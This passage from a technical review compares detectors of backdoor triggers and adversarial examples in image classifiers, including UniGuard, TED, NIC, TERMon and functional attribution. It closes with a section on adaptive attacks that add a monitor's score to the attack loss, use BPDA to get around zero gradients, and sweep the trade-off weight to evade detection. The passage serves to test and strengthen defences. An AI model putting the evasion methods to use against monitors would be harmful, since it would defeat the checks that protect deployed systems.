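The autoencoder is clearly essential to UniGuard, but this experiment doesn't show why. Removing it takes away the sequence model and also increases the detector's input from 60 numbers per image to 18 × 400 = 7,200. One-class detectors often do badly with that many inputs and few training examples, whatever the inputs represent. To separate these explanations, one test would compress the 7,200 numbers to 60 with a method that ignores order, and another would keep the LSTM but train it on the layers in a shuffled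 order. If either version still caught 99% of triggers, the order of the layers would not explain why the autoencoder is essential.

An experiment that monitored fewer layers gives somewhat better support for following an input through the whole network. Fu and colleagues compared the first five layers, the last five, and five spread evenly across the network. The evenly spread set did best, with 99.3% detection, although its false-positive rate was 3.8%. Using every second layer raised detection to 99.5% and lowered the false-positive rate to 1.6%. So a monitor can skip layers, but probably shouldn't skip a whole stage of the network.

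The Fourier transform contributes less. Without it, detection stayed at 99.1%, but the false-positive rate rose to 4.0%. Fu and colleagues justify the transform by analogy with signal processing, where it can reveal patterns that are hard to see over time. The analogy is loose because the encoder has already merged the layers into one summary of 60 numbers, which, unlike successive moments, have no natural order. The transform may simply make it easier to set an accurate threshold.

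All of these experiments used SSDT triggers, so the autoencoder may matter more or less against PGD than the fall to 1.8% suggests.

### TED on evasion attacks

TED is the clearest case of a backdoor monitor applied unchanged to a gradient attack. At a preset false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 51.5% of FGSM images. Fu and colleagues describe this as a failure and leave TED out of their other evasion tests, so they report no result for PGD.

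"Failure" is a fair word if TED is supposed to be the only defence. An attacker who sent two different FGSM images would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one past it, if the two results were independent. But TED still caught about half of the attacks. If its actual false-positive rate was near the preset 1%, that is roughly fifty times as many as it would have caught by flagging inputs at random at the same rate. TED therefore detects something abnormal in the path of many FGSM images through the layers, even though it wasn't designed to.

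TED might do better on PGD than on FGSM. Both of the other detectors that Fu and colleagues compared with UniGuard did far better on PGD. These are the detection rates on the model without a backdoor, at a preset false-positive rate of 5%:

| Attack | NIC | ContraNet | UniGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.3% | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| FGSM | 34.9% | 72.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepFool | 39.9% | 46.5% | 98.3% |
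| JSMA | 10.2% | 49.2% | 99.95% |
| Boundary | 3.5% | 52.7% | 98.6% |

PGD was by far the easiest attack for NIC and ContraNet to detect. NIC's detection rate on the Boundary attack was below 5%, its intended false positive rate.

The detectors caught PGD more often than FGSM, although both attacks had the same budget. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 8/255, so its perturbation is at least as large as PGD's. If the detectors were responding mainly to the amount of change in the pixels, they should have caught FGSM at least as often. More likely, PGD's repeated steps drive an image further into the wrong class, and the deeper layers then take more extreme values. This also counts against the expectation of NIC's designers that L∞ attacks would be detectable in the first few layers, although the two perturbations also differ in texture, which could contribute to the gap.

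ContraNet compares an image with a reconstruction and is not an activation monitor. It is a useful comparison because it works very differently from NIC but also detects PGD much more easily than the other four attacks. At the stricter 1% setting, it caught only 23% each of DeepFool and Boundary images.

ContraNet and UniGuard were evidently scored on different sets of images for the Boundary attack. ContraNet's three rates, at settings of 1%, 3% and 5%, correspond to whole numbers of images only if its set contained 74 images or a multiple of 74, whereas UniGuard's rates fit a set of 140. The gap between their results on this attack is too large to be explained by the difference in images, but comparing close results would require the same images throughout.

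### NIC on triggers

NIC was tested in the opposite direction, on backdoors instead of evasion attacks, and performed poorly. At a preset false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 38% of images with BadNet's white square, the simplest of the five triggers. Fu and colleagues then dropped NIC from the backdoor comparison.

This seems to conflict with the NIC paper's claim that NIC can detect backdoors. Fu and colleagues suggest that the type of backdoor explains the discrepancy. The earlier tests used the Trojan attack, in which the attacker first computes a trigger that strongly affects an existing model and then retrains the model to strengthen the effect. Unlike the white square, which is made without using the model's gradients, such a trigger resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, so NIC may have been detecting something close to its usual target.

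There are two reasons not to read too much into the contrast between 38% on triggers and 96% on PGD. First, the trigger result is at a 1% setting and the PGD result is at 5%. NIC would presumably have caught more triggers with the looser threshold, and the NIC paper normally allowed 10%. Second, Fu and colleagues could not get the original code to work, so they wrote their own version, starting from one in a published review. NIC's weak result on triggers may partly reflect that rewriting.

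### Conflicting results for TED

The same caution applies to TED, even though Fu and colleagues ran its released code. They report that it did well on BadNet, WaNet and SSDT triggers but caught only 49.2% of Blend triggers at a 1% setting and 52.0% at 5%. Given these two rates, TED's AUROC on Blend could not have been higher than about 0.976, even if every remaining triggered image had scored just below the 5% threshold.

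*TED++* reports a better result for the original TED on a Blend backdoor, also with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. The AUROC was 0.977 with 20 clean images per class, 0.984 with ten and 0.992 with five. *TED-LaST* also tested TED on a "Hello Kitty" picture, but used a smaller network and put only random parts of the picture in the poisoned training images. The reported precision and F1 score (a measure that combines precision with the detection rate) imply that TED caught about 98% of triggered images at a 5% setting. Both papers propose a replacement for TED, so there was no obvious incentive to overstate its performance, though they share some authors with the original paper.

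Small differences in set-up could explain much of this. In the same *TED++* tests, TED's AUROC on Blend fell to 0.37 with only two clean images per class, and on some other triggers it was below 0.8 even with 20. A fainter trigger or a different choice of layers might matter as much. The 51.5% on FGSM is a single result, and because TED's performance varies so much, another laboratory could plausibly get a much higher or lower figure.

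### An earlier test of four detectors

The idea of using one detector for both attacks predates UniGuard. In 2020, Jin and colleagues tested four adversarial-example detectors on backdoors. One uses the label switches between layers described earlier, and its score is simple enough to work out by hand.

The nearest-neighbour classifier at each layer predicts a label from the five closest clean inputs, after principal component analysis has reduced the activations to 100 numbers. Jin and colleagues measured how often clean inputs switch label between each pair of neighbouring layers. Call this share p_i for the i-th pair. A new input gets the score

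LL = Σ log q_i

where q_i is p_i if the input's label switches at that point and 1 − p_i if it stays the same. The score is the log-likelihood of the input's pattern of switches, judged by what clean inputs do, and the detector flags inputs with a low score.

Suppose a small network has three such pairs, with switching rates of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. An input that never switches scores log 0.70 + log 0.95 + log 0.98, or about −0.43. One that switches only at the first pair scores −1.28, which is not very unusual, since many clean inputs do the same. One that switches only at the last pair scores −4.32. The method therefore gives most weight to late switches, which both attacks tend to cause.

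The other three detectors were model mutation, which adds random noise to the model's weights; kernel density; and local intrinsic dimensionality, which compares the distances from an input to its nearest clean neighbours. Each table cell gives the AUROC on Carlini-Wagner adversarial examples, then on triggered images.

| Detector | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces, watermark trigger | Faces, square trigger |
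|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label switches between layers | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.945 / 0.949 |
| Model mutation | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.849 / 0.808 | 0.925 / 0.965 |
| Kernel density | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.808 / 0.996 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.925 / 0.967 | 0.907 / 0.993 | 0.851 / 0.759 | 0.829 / 0.877 |

The layer-by-layer method was the most consistent of the four. Its lowest AUROC was 0.85, and it never did worse on triggers than on the attack it was designed for. Kernel density was nearly perfect on three of the triggers but much weaker on adversarial examples, and it was weak on both attacks with the watermark. These results fit the idea that a path through several layers is a more general signal than distance in one layer.

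These results are mainly of historical interest as evidence about PGD, because the experiments used small networks and fixed triggers and didn't test PGD. Jin and colleagues also chose several settings by experiment, and on the face models they used only the last five layers because the early ones were uninformative. NIC's 38% on BadNet triggers at a 1% setting doesn't necessarily contradict these results, which are AUROCs rather than detection rates at a strict threshold.

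The layer-by-layer method was also slow. It took about four to seven times as long as the model's own prediction, or roughly 50 milliseconds per image on the face models.

### Missing replications and PGD tests

Nobody seems to have independently replicated UniGuard, so its results on PGD come only from one group's experiments, which used one budget and an attack that others can't reproduce exactly. Nobody seems to have published the missing figure for TED on PGD either, and the two successors to TED published in 2025 report results only on backdoors.

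Both successors change TED in ways that could help against PGD. *TED++* adds a check on distance. At each layer, it estimates how far apart clean images of the predicted class usually are, and gives the worst possible rank to any input that lies further than that from its nearest neighbour in the class. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC over nine backdoors from 0.83 to 0.97. The check might also catch a PGD image of a cat that the model classifies as a dog, because such an image can be unusually far from all the stored dog images even if its nearest neighbour at every layer is a dog.

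*TED-LaST* compares an input's ranks only with those of clean inputs that have the same predicted label, and gives more weight to layers that separate that class well from the others. On a backdoor designed to hide from monitors of this type, the F1 score rose from 69% to 94%. The label-specific comparison could help with PGD too, since a path that is normal for some classes may be rare for the predicted class. The extra weight on well-separated layers would help if PGD images look abnormal there, but by the last few layers a successful attack may have made the image look like a typical member of the wrong class.

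## Results for monitors that use summary statistics or trusted examples

UniGuard keeps 400 numbers from every convolutional layer. A monitor that kept far fewer would use fewer resources and be easier to build into hardware. TERMon keeps only eight numbers per input, and it misses most PGD images. Functional attribution makes small changes to the model's weights instead of reading activations. It then checks whether the model's response to an input changes in the same way as its response to trusted examples. It separates PGD images from clean ones well, but the reported results cover only batches of inputs, and the method needs much more computing.

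### How TERMon scores an input

Sateesan and Dushku built TERMon to catch corrupted weights, not backdoors or altered inputs. They had small devices in mind, such as remote sensors and satellites, where a hardware fault or a deliberate attack can flip bits in the memory that holds the weights. TERMon runs on its own circuit and decides within two clock cycles of receiving these eight numbers:

| Place in the network | What TERMon records |
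|---|---|
| Input | Mean and standard deviation of the pixel values |
| First convolutional layer | Mean activation, and the share of activations that are zero |
| First fully connected layer | Largest activation |
| Output | Highest probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy |

TERMon learns a normal range from clean inputs for each of the eight numbers and each predicted class. It flags an input if any of its eight numbers falls outside the range for the predicted class. Each range excludes a fraction α/(2d) of the clean values at each end, where α is the intended false-positive rate and d is the number of features (here eight). With α at 1%, that fraction is 0.0625%. Sateesan and Dushku fitted the ranges on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, about 5,000 per class, so each end of a range excludes only about three images. The false-positive rate on 8,000 test images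 was 1.03%.

### Detection rates for PGD and FGSM

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on a small network with three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 0.6 million weights. They attacked the network with FGSM and ten-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and ran TERMon on the images that fooled the network.

TERMon flagged 16.1% of the 3,339 successful PGD images and 1.3% of the 3,233 successful FGSM images. That is about 42 FGSM images, compared with about 33 expected from false alarms alone, and the difference could easily be chance. With TERMon in place, PGD's joint success rate was still about 70%.

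TERMon did much better on random bit flips in the model's weights, the fault it was built for. Sateesan and Dushku tested 18 versions of the model corrupted this way. Ten had lost between 50 and 74 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of their inputs. In the other eight, accuracy had hardly changed and TERMon flagged about 1% of inputs, the same as for the intact model. The 18 versions come from only three sequences of flips, so they are not independent tests, but they still make a coding mistake an unlikely explanation for the PGD result.

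### Why most PGD images stay within the ranges

The two input features are of little use against PGD because the attack barely changes them. If an image has a pixel standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack moves every pixel by the full 8/255 (0.031) in a pattern unrelated to the image, the standard deviation rises to √(0.2² + 0.031²), or about 0.202. Ordinary photographs differ in standard deviation by far more than this 0.002 increase. The mean changes even less if the attack brightens about as many pixels as it darkens.

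In the first convolutional layer, TERMon records only totals for the whole layer. If two channels output (2, 0) on one image and (0, 2) on another, the mean and the share of zeros are the same for both images, even though different features are active. A PGD perturbation can therefore change which features are active without changing either number much.

The output features have a different weakness because attacked and clean images can produce similar values. An attack that runs for all its steps often leaves the model confident in the wrong label, but the model is normally confident on clean images too. An attack that leaves the model unsure also looks normal, because some clean images are hard to classify. Sateesan and Dushku found this second overlap when they tested TERMon on photographs of house numbers, and it probably occurs with many FGSM images too.

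The remaining feature is the largest activation in the first fully connected layer. It is a good sign of corrupted weights, since flipping one bit in the exponent of an ordinary weight can make it enormous. A small change to the pixels has no comparable effect. The 16.1% of PGD images that TERMon flagged must have fallen outside the range for at least one feature, but the published results don't break them down by feature.

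Comparing an input with the ranges for its predicted class improved detection. When Sateesan and Dushku used a single range per feature for all classes, detection of PGD fell from 16.1% to 4.1%. They explain that a successful attack changes the predicted class, so values that are normal for images in general may be unusual for the new class.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a Mahalanobis detector that used the same eight numbers and the average for the predicted class caught only 2.5%. One likely reason is that Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations, while TERMon checks each feature separately. If the features were independent and normally distributed, TERMon's ranges would end about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, and the Mahalanobis threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would be 20.1. An input that was 3.5 standard deviations out on one feature and typical on the other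 seven would score about 12.25 + 7 = 19.25, so only TERMon would flag it. The Mahalanobis detector also used one covariance matrix for all classes, while TERMon's ranges reflect how much each class varies.

### Comparing TERMon with UniGuard

UniGuard caught about 97% of PGD images from the same data set, at the same budget and nearly the same false-positive rate. (Sateesan and Dushku also discuss a detector named UniGuard, but theirs is an unrelated system, described in *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023), that looks for anomalies in a chip's power use.) The two tests differ in several ways at once:

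| | TERMon | UniGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Small network with five main layers | ResNet-18 |
| Numbers taken from each input | 8 | 7,200 |
| Inner layers it reads | First convolutional and first fully connected | Every convolutional layer |
| Rule | A separate range for each number and class | A learned summary of the sequence of layers, then a one-class detector |
| PGD steps | 10 | Not stated |
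| PGD images caught | 16.1% | 97.3% |

TERMon's features must account for some of the gap. Its eight numbers contain almost nothing about which features of an object the network has detected, and nothing from the second and third convolutional layers. It therefore can't follow an image's gradual change from a cat to a truck, which UniGuard's designers believe their monitor detects. TERMon's hardware encoding doesn't contribute to the gap, because it gives exactly the same decisions as an ordinary numerical check of the ranges.

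But recording more numbers might not be enough. Sateesan and Dushku added 224 numbers to the original eight in their Mahalanobis detector, one for the average activation of each channel in all three convolutional layers. Its detection rate for images of house numbers rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%. When the weights were badly corrupted, the 128 channel averages from the last convolutional layer caught 1.3% of inputs, while the original eight numbers caught 66.4%. They suggest that many weakly affected numbers can dilute the few informative ones. They report no PGD results for the larger feature sets, which would have been the most useful comparison here. UniGuard's results also depended on how it combined its numbers, since it missed nearly all triggers without its sequence model.

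The remaining differences could matter too. ResNet-18 has many more layers in which an attacked image might look abnormal. TERMon's model misclassified 16% of clean test images, so uncertain predictions may have widened its normal ranges. UniGuard's PGD may also have run for more steps and pushed images further into the wrong class.

No published test seems to separate these causes. A tester could start by running both monitors on the same model and the same PGD images. The next step would be to feed TERMon's eight numbers to UniGuard's one-class detector and, in a separate test, apply TERMon's range checks to UniGuard's layer outputs. If the range checks detected the attacks well on the full layer outputs, TERMon's problem would be mainly the eight numbers it uses.

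### Lasting and one-off anomalies

TERMon raises an alarm only after flagging two of the last three inputs. If it flags each input independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm in any such window is

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The table applies this formula to the flag rates that Sateesan and Dushku measured.

| Inputs in the window | Share flagged (p) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs, intact model | 1.03% | 0.03% |
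| Clean inputs, the harmful corruption that TERMon flagged least | 66.5% | 74% |
| Three successful PGD images | 16.1% | 7% |
| Three successful FGSM images | 1.3% | 0.05% |

Corrupted weights stay corrupted, so TERMon has another chance to detect them with each new input. Even in the harmful case that was hardest to detect, the chance of an alarm within twelve inputs was at least 99%. A PGD image leaves the model intact, and the next input is probably clean, so TERMon gets no further evidence of the attack. A lone PGD image sets off the alarm only if TERMon flags it and also flags one of the two inputs before it or the two after it. The chance of this is about 0.7% at TERMon's flagging rates, and would be only about 4% even if TERMon flagged every PGD image.

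The rule could still expose an attacker who sends many PGD images in a row, since thirty successful ones would set off the alarm more than half the time. But the attacker can avoid this by leaving enough clean inputs between attacks, and an alarm that comes after several successes may be too late.

A backdoor is a lasting change, but it shows only on triggered inputs, so a monitor of this kind may get no more evidence of it than it gets from a single PGD image. If someone planted the backdoor before the defender fitted the ranges, any slight change it caused in how the model handles clean inputs would count as normal. Sateesan and Dushku did not test TERMon on backdoors.

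What the system should do after an alarm also depends on whether the anomaly is lasting. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes another hardware monitor for flipped bits, which records activation statistics such as entropy and sparsity from every layer. When it detects an anomaly, it treats the model as compromised, looks for the affected layers and resets outlying weights to the layer's average. This repair is reasonable for corrupted memory, but if a PGD image caused the alarm, the repair could only damage a healthy model, and the next PGD image would probably still work.

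### A Mahalanobis monitor on standard and robust classifiers

In EleutherAI's exploratory 2024 test, the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC on adversarial images was around 0.8 for a standard classifier, depending on the layer.

This result may be close to TERMon's 16.1%, although it looks much better. If clean and adversarial scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a detection rate of about 13% at a 1% false-positive rate. Real scores may not have that shape, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

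The same monitor did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, and there are at least two plausible explanations. Adversarial training teaches a model to label perturbed images correctly, so a perturbation may move the activations less. Or the images that still fool a robust model may need to have features that the model normally associates with the wrong class, which would make their activations look like those of clean images from that class.

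Alternatively, many of the attacks on the robust classifier may have failed, in which case the monitor correctly detected little abnormal in those images. EleutherAI's write-up doesn't specify the attack, its budget, or whether the test counted only successful attacks, so it doesn't give enough information to tell whether this happened.

EleutherAI also tried features based on attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if part of a layer's activations were replaced with their average. On the robust classifier, these features did slightly better than chance at most layers. That is too weak for a useful monitor, but it suggests that the attacks left some trace that the distance score missed.

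Anyone who retrains a model to resist PGD should therefore refit the monitor and test it again. Adversarial training may still be worthwhile, since it reduces the number of attacks that succeed, but the monitor may catch a smaller share of those that still succeed.

### How functional attribution works

Functional attribution, from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, starts from the idea that two inputs that rely on the same mechanism should react alike when the model's weights change slightly. If weakening a wing detector makes the model less sure about trusted pictures of aeroplanes, it should also make the model less sure about a new one. A picture that gets the label "aeroplane" because of a trigger should react differently. The method has four steps:

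1. Split the trusted set into two parts.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take 2,000 small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on images from the first part, pulls the weights back towards their trained values, and adds random noise.
3. After each step, compute the loss on every image in the second part and on every test image. For the label, use the one that the original model predicted, so no correct labels are needed.
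4. Calculate how closely each test image's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted images.

The basic score of an input x is

score(x) = average over trusted images z of corr( ℓ_z , ℓ_x )

where ℓ_z and ℓ_x are the lists of losses for z and x across the steps. A low score is abnormal. Suppose that over three steps a trusted aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. A new aeroplane with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with it. A triggered image with losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 has a correlation of 0.

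Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested two variants. The first averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a clean image should match at least one class well. The second does the same with the concordance coefficient, a stricter measure that also falls when two lists differ in level or spread. It is only 0.36 for the two aeroplanes above. The stricter measure helps with backdoors because triggered images tend to have higher and more variable losses when the weights change.

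Their theoretical argument begins with an approximation for the covariance of two losses:

cov( ℓ_z , ℓ_x ) ≈ g_zᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g_x

Here g_z and g_x are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, H measures how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and β and γ are settings of the sampling procedure. The score depends on whether two inputs rely on the same directions in weight space. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact should depend mostly on directions that hardly affect the loss on clean images, so triggered and trusted inputs should rely on mostly different directions.

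In a test on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on clean images, while triggered images required 1,605. But the quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was 1.15, which is not a large margin.

The argument doesn't apply directly to PGD, because PGD doesn't plant a mechanism that must avoid interfering with clean images. If functional attribution detects PGD, this is probably because unusual combinations of ordinary features also make the loss respond unusually to changes in the weights.

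### Results on backdoors

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image classifiers with published results for many defences. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on 25 of its combinations of trigger and data set, with 5% of the training images poisoned. They scored each defence as

DER = (1 + fall in trigger success − fall in clean accuracy) / 2

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) adds 1 to the fall in a trigger's success rate, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy, and halves the result. A rise in either counts as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the trigger's success rate from 98% to 3% and lowers clean accuracy by four percentage points scores (1 + 0.95 − 0.04)/2, or 0.955. A monitor loses clean accuracy when it rejects clean images.

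| Data set | Best existing defence | Average correlation | Best class, correlation | Best class, concordance | Offline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 tests | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

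The best existing defence differs between data sets, but STRIP was the best over all 25 tests. The offline version compares test inputs with one another as well as with the trusted set. It uses UMAP to map them all according to their correlations, then scores each one by its distance from the ten nearest trusted images.

These scores are upper limits because the researchers gave every monitor, including STRIP, the threshold that produced its highest DER. A defender could not do this without knowing which inputs carried triggers. The best online version also changes from one data set to the next, and a defender would have to pick one in advance. The advantage was smaller when only 0.1% of training images were poisoned, with the best online version averaging 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59.

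### Results on PGD

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran clean images, triggered images, PGD images and photographs of house numbers through a single CIFAR-10 model with a blended-picture backdoor. The PGD attack ran for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255 and pushed every image towards the next class in the list. On a UMAP plot of the correlations, images grouped mainly by class, and clean and PGD images formed separate subgroups within the classes. Triggered images were separate from clean images of the backdoor's target class, and house numbers formed their own groups.

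The map suggests that functional attribution responds to more than backdoors, but the choice of targets makes the PGD groups hard to interpret. Since the attack always targeted the next class, every PGD image classified as a cat was originally an image of a bird. Those images could form a group because they all show birds, regardless of the attack's effect. Clean bird images misclassified as cats would have been a useful control.

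In an appendix experiment on a ResNet-18 without a backdoor, the paper's offline version reached an AUROC of 0.982 on PGD, 0.972 on AutoAttack, 0.888 on Square (an attack that needs only the model's outputs), and 0.880 on FGSM. Here too, PGD was easier to detect than FGSM.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't report a detection rate for PGD at a fixed false-positive rate, and it can't be calculated from the AUROC alone. An AUROC of 0.982 is compatible with any detection rate from 0% to 99% at a 1% false-positive rate. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the rate would be about 74%. UniGuard's 97% detection rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.96, so these figures don't show which monitor detects PGD better.

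They also report no PGD result for the online versions. The offline version may succeed partly because the same batch contains many attacked images, and similar attacks can pull one another away from the trusted images on the map. A single PGD image among thousands of clean ones would have no similar attacks to pull it away. The appendix doesn't give the budget for this experiment either.

### The cost of functional attribution

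Functional attribution runs every input through the model once for each set of perturbed weights. On one H100 GPU, Lyons Keenan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes to score 12,000 images with 2,000 sets of weights, or 120 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 milliseconds for STRIP. In a test on one backdoor, about 250 sets of weights worked nearly as well, which would cut the time to about 15 milliseconds per image.

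These times come from large batches, in which each perturbed copy of the model scores all the images. To score inputs one at a time, a defender would have to perturb the weights again for each input or store the perturbed models. A ResNet-18 takes up about 45 megabytes, so 250 copies would need roughly 11 gigabytes.

The trusted set can be small but has to be reliable. On the same backdoor, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger, the AUROC of the best-class correlation fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the trusted images lowered it to 0.717, but the AUROC of the simple average correlation stayed at 0.985. The simple average may therefore be safer if the trusted images are noisier than the test images.

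Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation monitor that needs little compute, with a threshold low enough to catch most attacks, and then running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would save considerable compute, but functional attribution can't catch an attack that the monitor missed. If the monitor were TERMon at its 1% setting, functional attribution would never run on 84% of successful PGD images.

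## Testing against an attacker who knows the monitor

Nearly all the PGD results so far come from static attacks, which ignore the monitor. An attacker who knows the monitor can add its score to the loss and search for an image that the model misclassifies and the monitor scores as normal. A detection rate measured on static attacks covers only the misclassified images that ordinary PGD happens to find, and there may be many others within the same perturbation budget.

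In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested their own detector against attacks that ignored it and attacks that targeted it. The detector combines the strength of the model's outputs, the closeness of the decision boundary and the stability of the prediction when the image is flipped or cropped. With ordinary PGD at a budget of 4/255, 16% of ImageNet images fooled the Swin-T model and passed the detector at a 5% false-positive rate. When the attack also targeted the detector, 99% did. On a ResNet-50, the rate rose from 77% to 96%. The test with ordinary PGD also ranked the models wrongly, because Swin-T looked the safest of the four tested but was the easiest to attack when the attack targeted the detector.

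Simple activation monitors can do even worse. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using each detector's own score to guide the attack. One was a Mahalanobis monitor that uses each neuron's variance but ignores correlations between neurons. It caught almost none of the attacked images at a 5% false-positive rate. Its AUROC was 0.0055, which means that in more than 99% of pairs of one attacked and one clean image, the attacked image scored as more normal, so no threshold would have made the monitor useful.

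### What the test assumes and measures

Testers usually assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, the monitor's scoring rule, its fitted values and its threshold. A real attacker may know less, but a result that depends on secrecy holds only until the secret gets out. Within the budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

−L(x + δ, y) + λ · s(x + δ)

Here L is the model's loss on the correct label y, s is the monitor's score (higher means more abnormal), and λ sets the weight given to evading the monitor. With λ = 0, the attack is ordinary PGD.

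The main result is the joint success rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Yun and colleagues report 1 − joint success as the system's robust accuracy, which counts an input as handled correctly if the label is correct or the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that rejected every input would have a robust accuracy of 100%, so robust accuracy can't be interpreted without the false-positive rate.

A paper that leaves out this test should make that clear. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for language models, does so by limiting its threat model to attackers who don't optimise against the detector.

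### Signs that an attack is too weak

A low joint success rate may mean that the monitor is strong or that the attack was weak. The simplest check is to compare the adaptive attack with the static one. An informed attacker can always fall back on ordinary PGD, so an adaptive attack with a lower joint success rate than PGD is too weak to be a fair test of the monitor. Gursoy and Mansard's results show how easily this can happen. The table gives joint success rates at a 5% false-positive rate.

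| Model | λ = 0 (static) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

A tester who tried only λ = 4 on RegNet would have reported a joint success rate of 15% and might have called the detector robust. With that much weight on evasion, the attack mostly keeps the image looking normal and rarely changes its label. Testers therefore need to try a wide enough range of weights to see the joint success rate rise and then fall. Gursoy and Mansard also scaled the two gradients to the same length before combining them, so that λ measured the trade-off rather than a difference in units.

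Attacks should also get stronger with a larger budget and more steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that success never falls as the budget grows, that attacks with many steps beat one-step attacks, and that a very large budget reduces the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing. A monitor changes the expected result of the last check. If the budget covers the full brightness range, the attacker can submit a clean photograph of something else, which a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate will pass about 95% of the time. Joint success should therefore approach 95%.

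A detector for MNIST digits fails a version of this check. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that its designers reported missing at most 5% of adaptive attacks at a false-positive rate of up to 20%. They allowed the attacker a perturbation budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. For many digits, the attacker could therefore have turned the image into a genuine example of another, which the detector would usually accept. The designers' attack evidently failed to find these images.

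Gradients can also be useless to the attack. TED, for instance, ranks stored images by their distance from the input, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves the ranks unchanged, so the gradient of the score is zero almost everywhere. PGD would then have no gradient to follow to evade TED, and the monitor would look stronger than it is. One remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real calculation forwards but replaces the ranking step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

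Gursoy and Mansard had a related problem because one part of their score contains a gradient, so differentiating the score would have required second derivatives. They recalculated that gradient at every step but treated it as a constant when computing the attack's direction. They also confirmed that their differentiable copy of the detector scored clean images the same as the deployed version did. Without that check, an attack may defeat the copy but fail against the deployed monitor.

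Some of this checking can be automatic. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six indicators that a gradient attack has gone wrong, with a fix for each kind of failure, and tests them on more than 15 models. Using the same images and random starting points for every monitor in a comparison, as *GraphRectify* (2026) does, also helps prevent a lucky start from determining the ranking.

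Similar detection rates across several attacks are reassuring only if the attacks differ enough. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a verifier network to judge another network's predictions, and included adaptive attacks in the training. On CIFAR-10, the verifier detected about 39% of successful attacks under each of three L∞ methods, but only 2.7% under a Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 budget of 3.0.

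The size of the budget may explain part of that drop. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.7, so the second attack was allowed a larger perturbation by that measure. At STL-10's standard image size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same change has an L2 length of about 5.2, and the verifier caught 62% of the L2 attacks on that dataset.

### Adaptive tests of *A Few Large Shifts*

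The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* relies on the idea that an attack makes a network's activations change abnormally fast at a few points between layers. To test this, Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered copies across 12 combinations of model and data set. The change exceeded its normal range at one or more points for 88% of attacked copies and 4% of copies with a harmless crop, flip or added noise.

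The detector never sees the clean original, so it uses two indirect scores. For recovery testing, small networks trained on clean data estimate the activations of earlier layers from those of the last one. If an image still resembles a cat in the middle layers but a truck at the end, these estimates should be poor. Logit-layer testing applies slight, learned transformations to the image and measures how much the output changes relative to the inner layers. The combined score is

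RLT = RT² + LT²

where RT and LT are the two scores, rescaled so that clean images follow a standard normal distribution. An image three standard deviations out on one score and average on the other gets a 9.

The table compares ordinary PGD with an adaptive attack on the combined score, both at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110. The adaptive attack used λ = 1 and BPDA.

| False-positive rate | Robust accuracy, static PGD | Robust accuracy, adaptive PGD | Clean images accepted and correctly classified |
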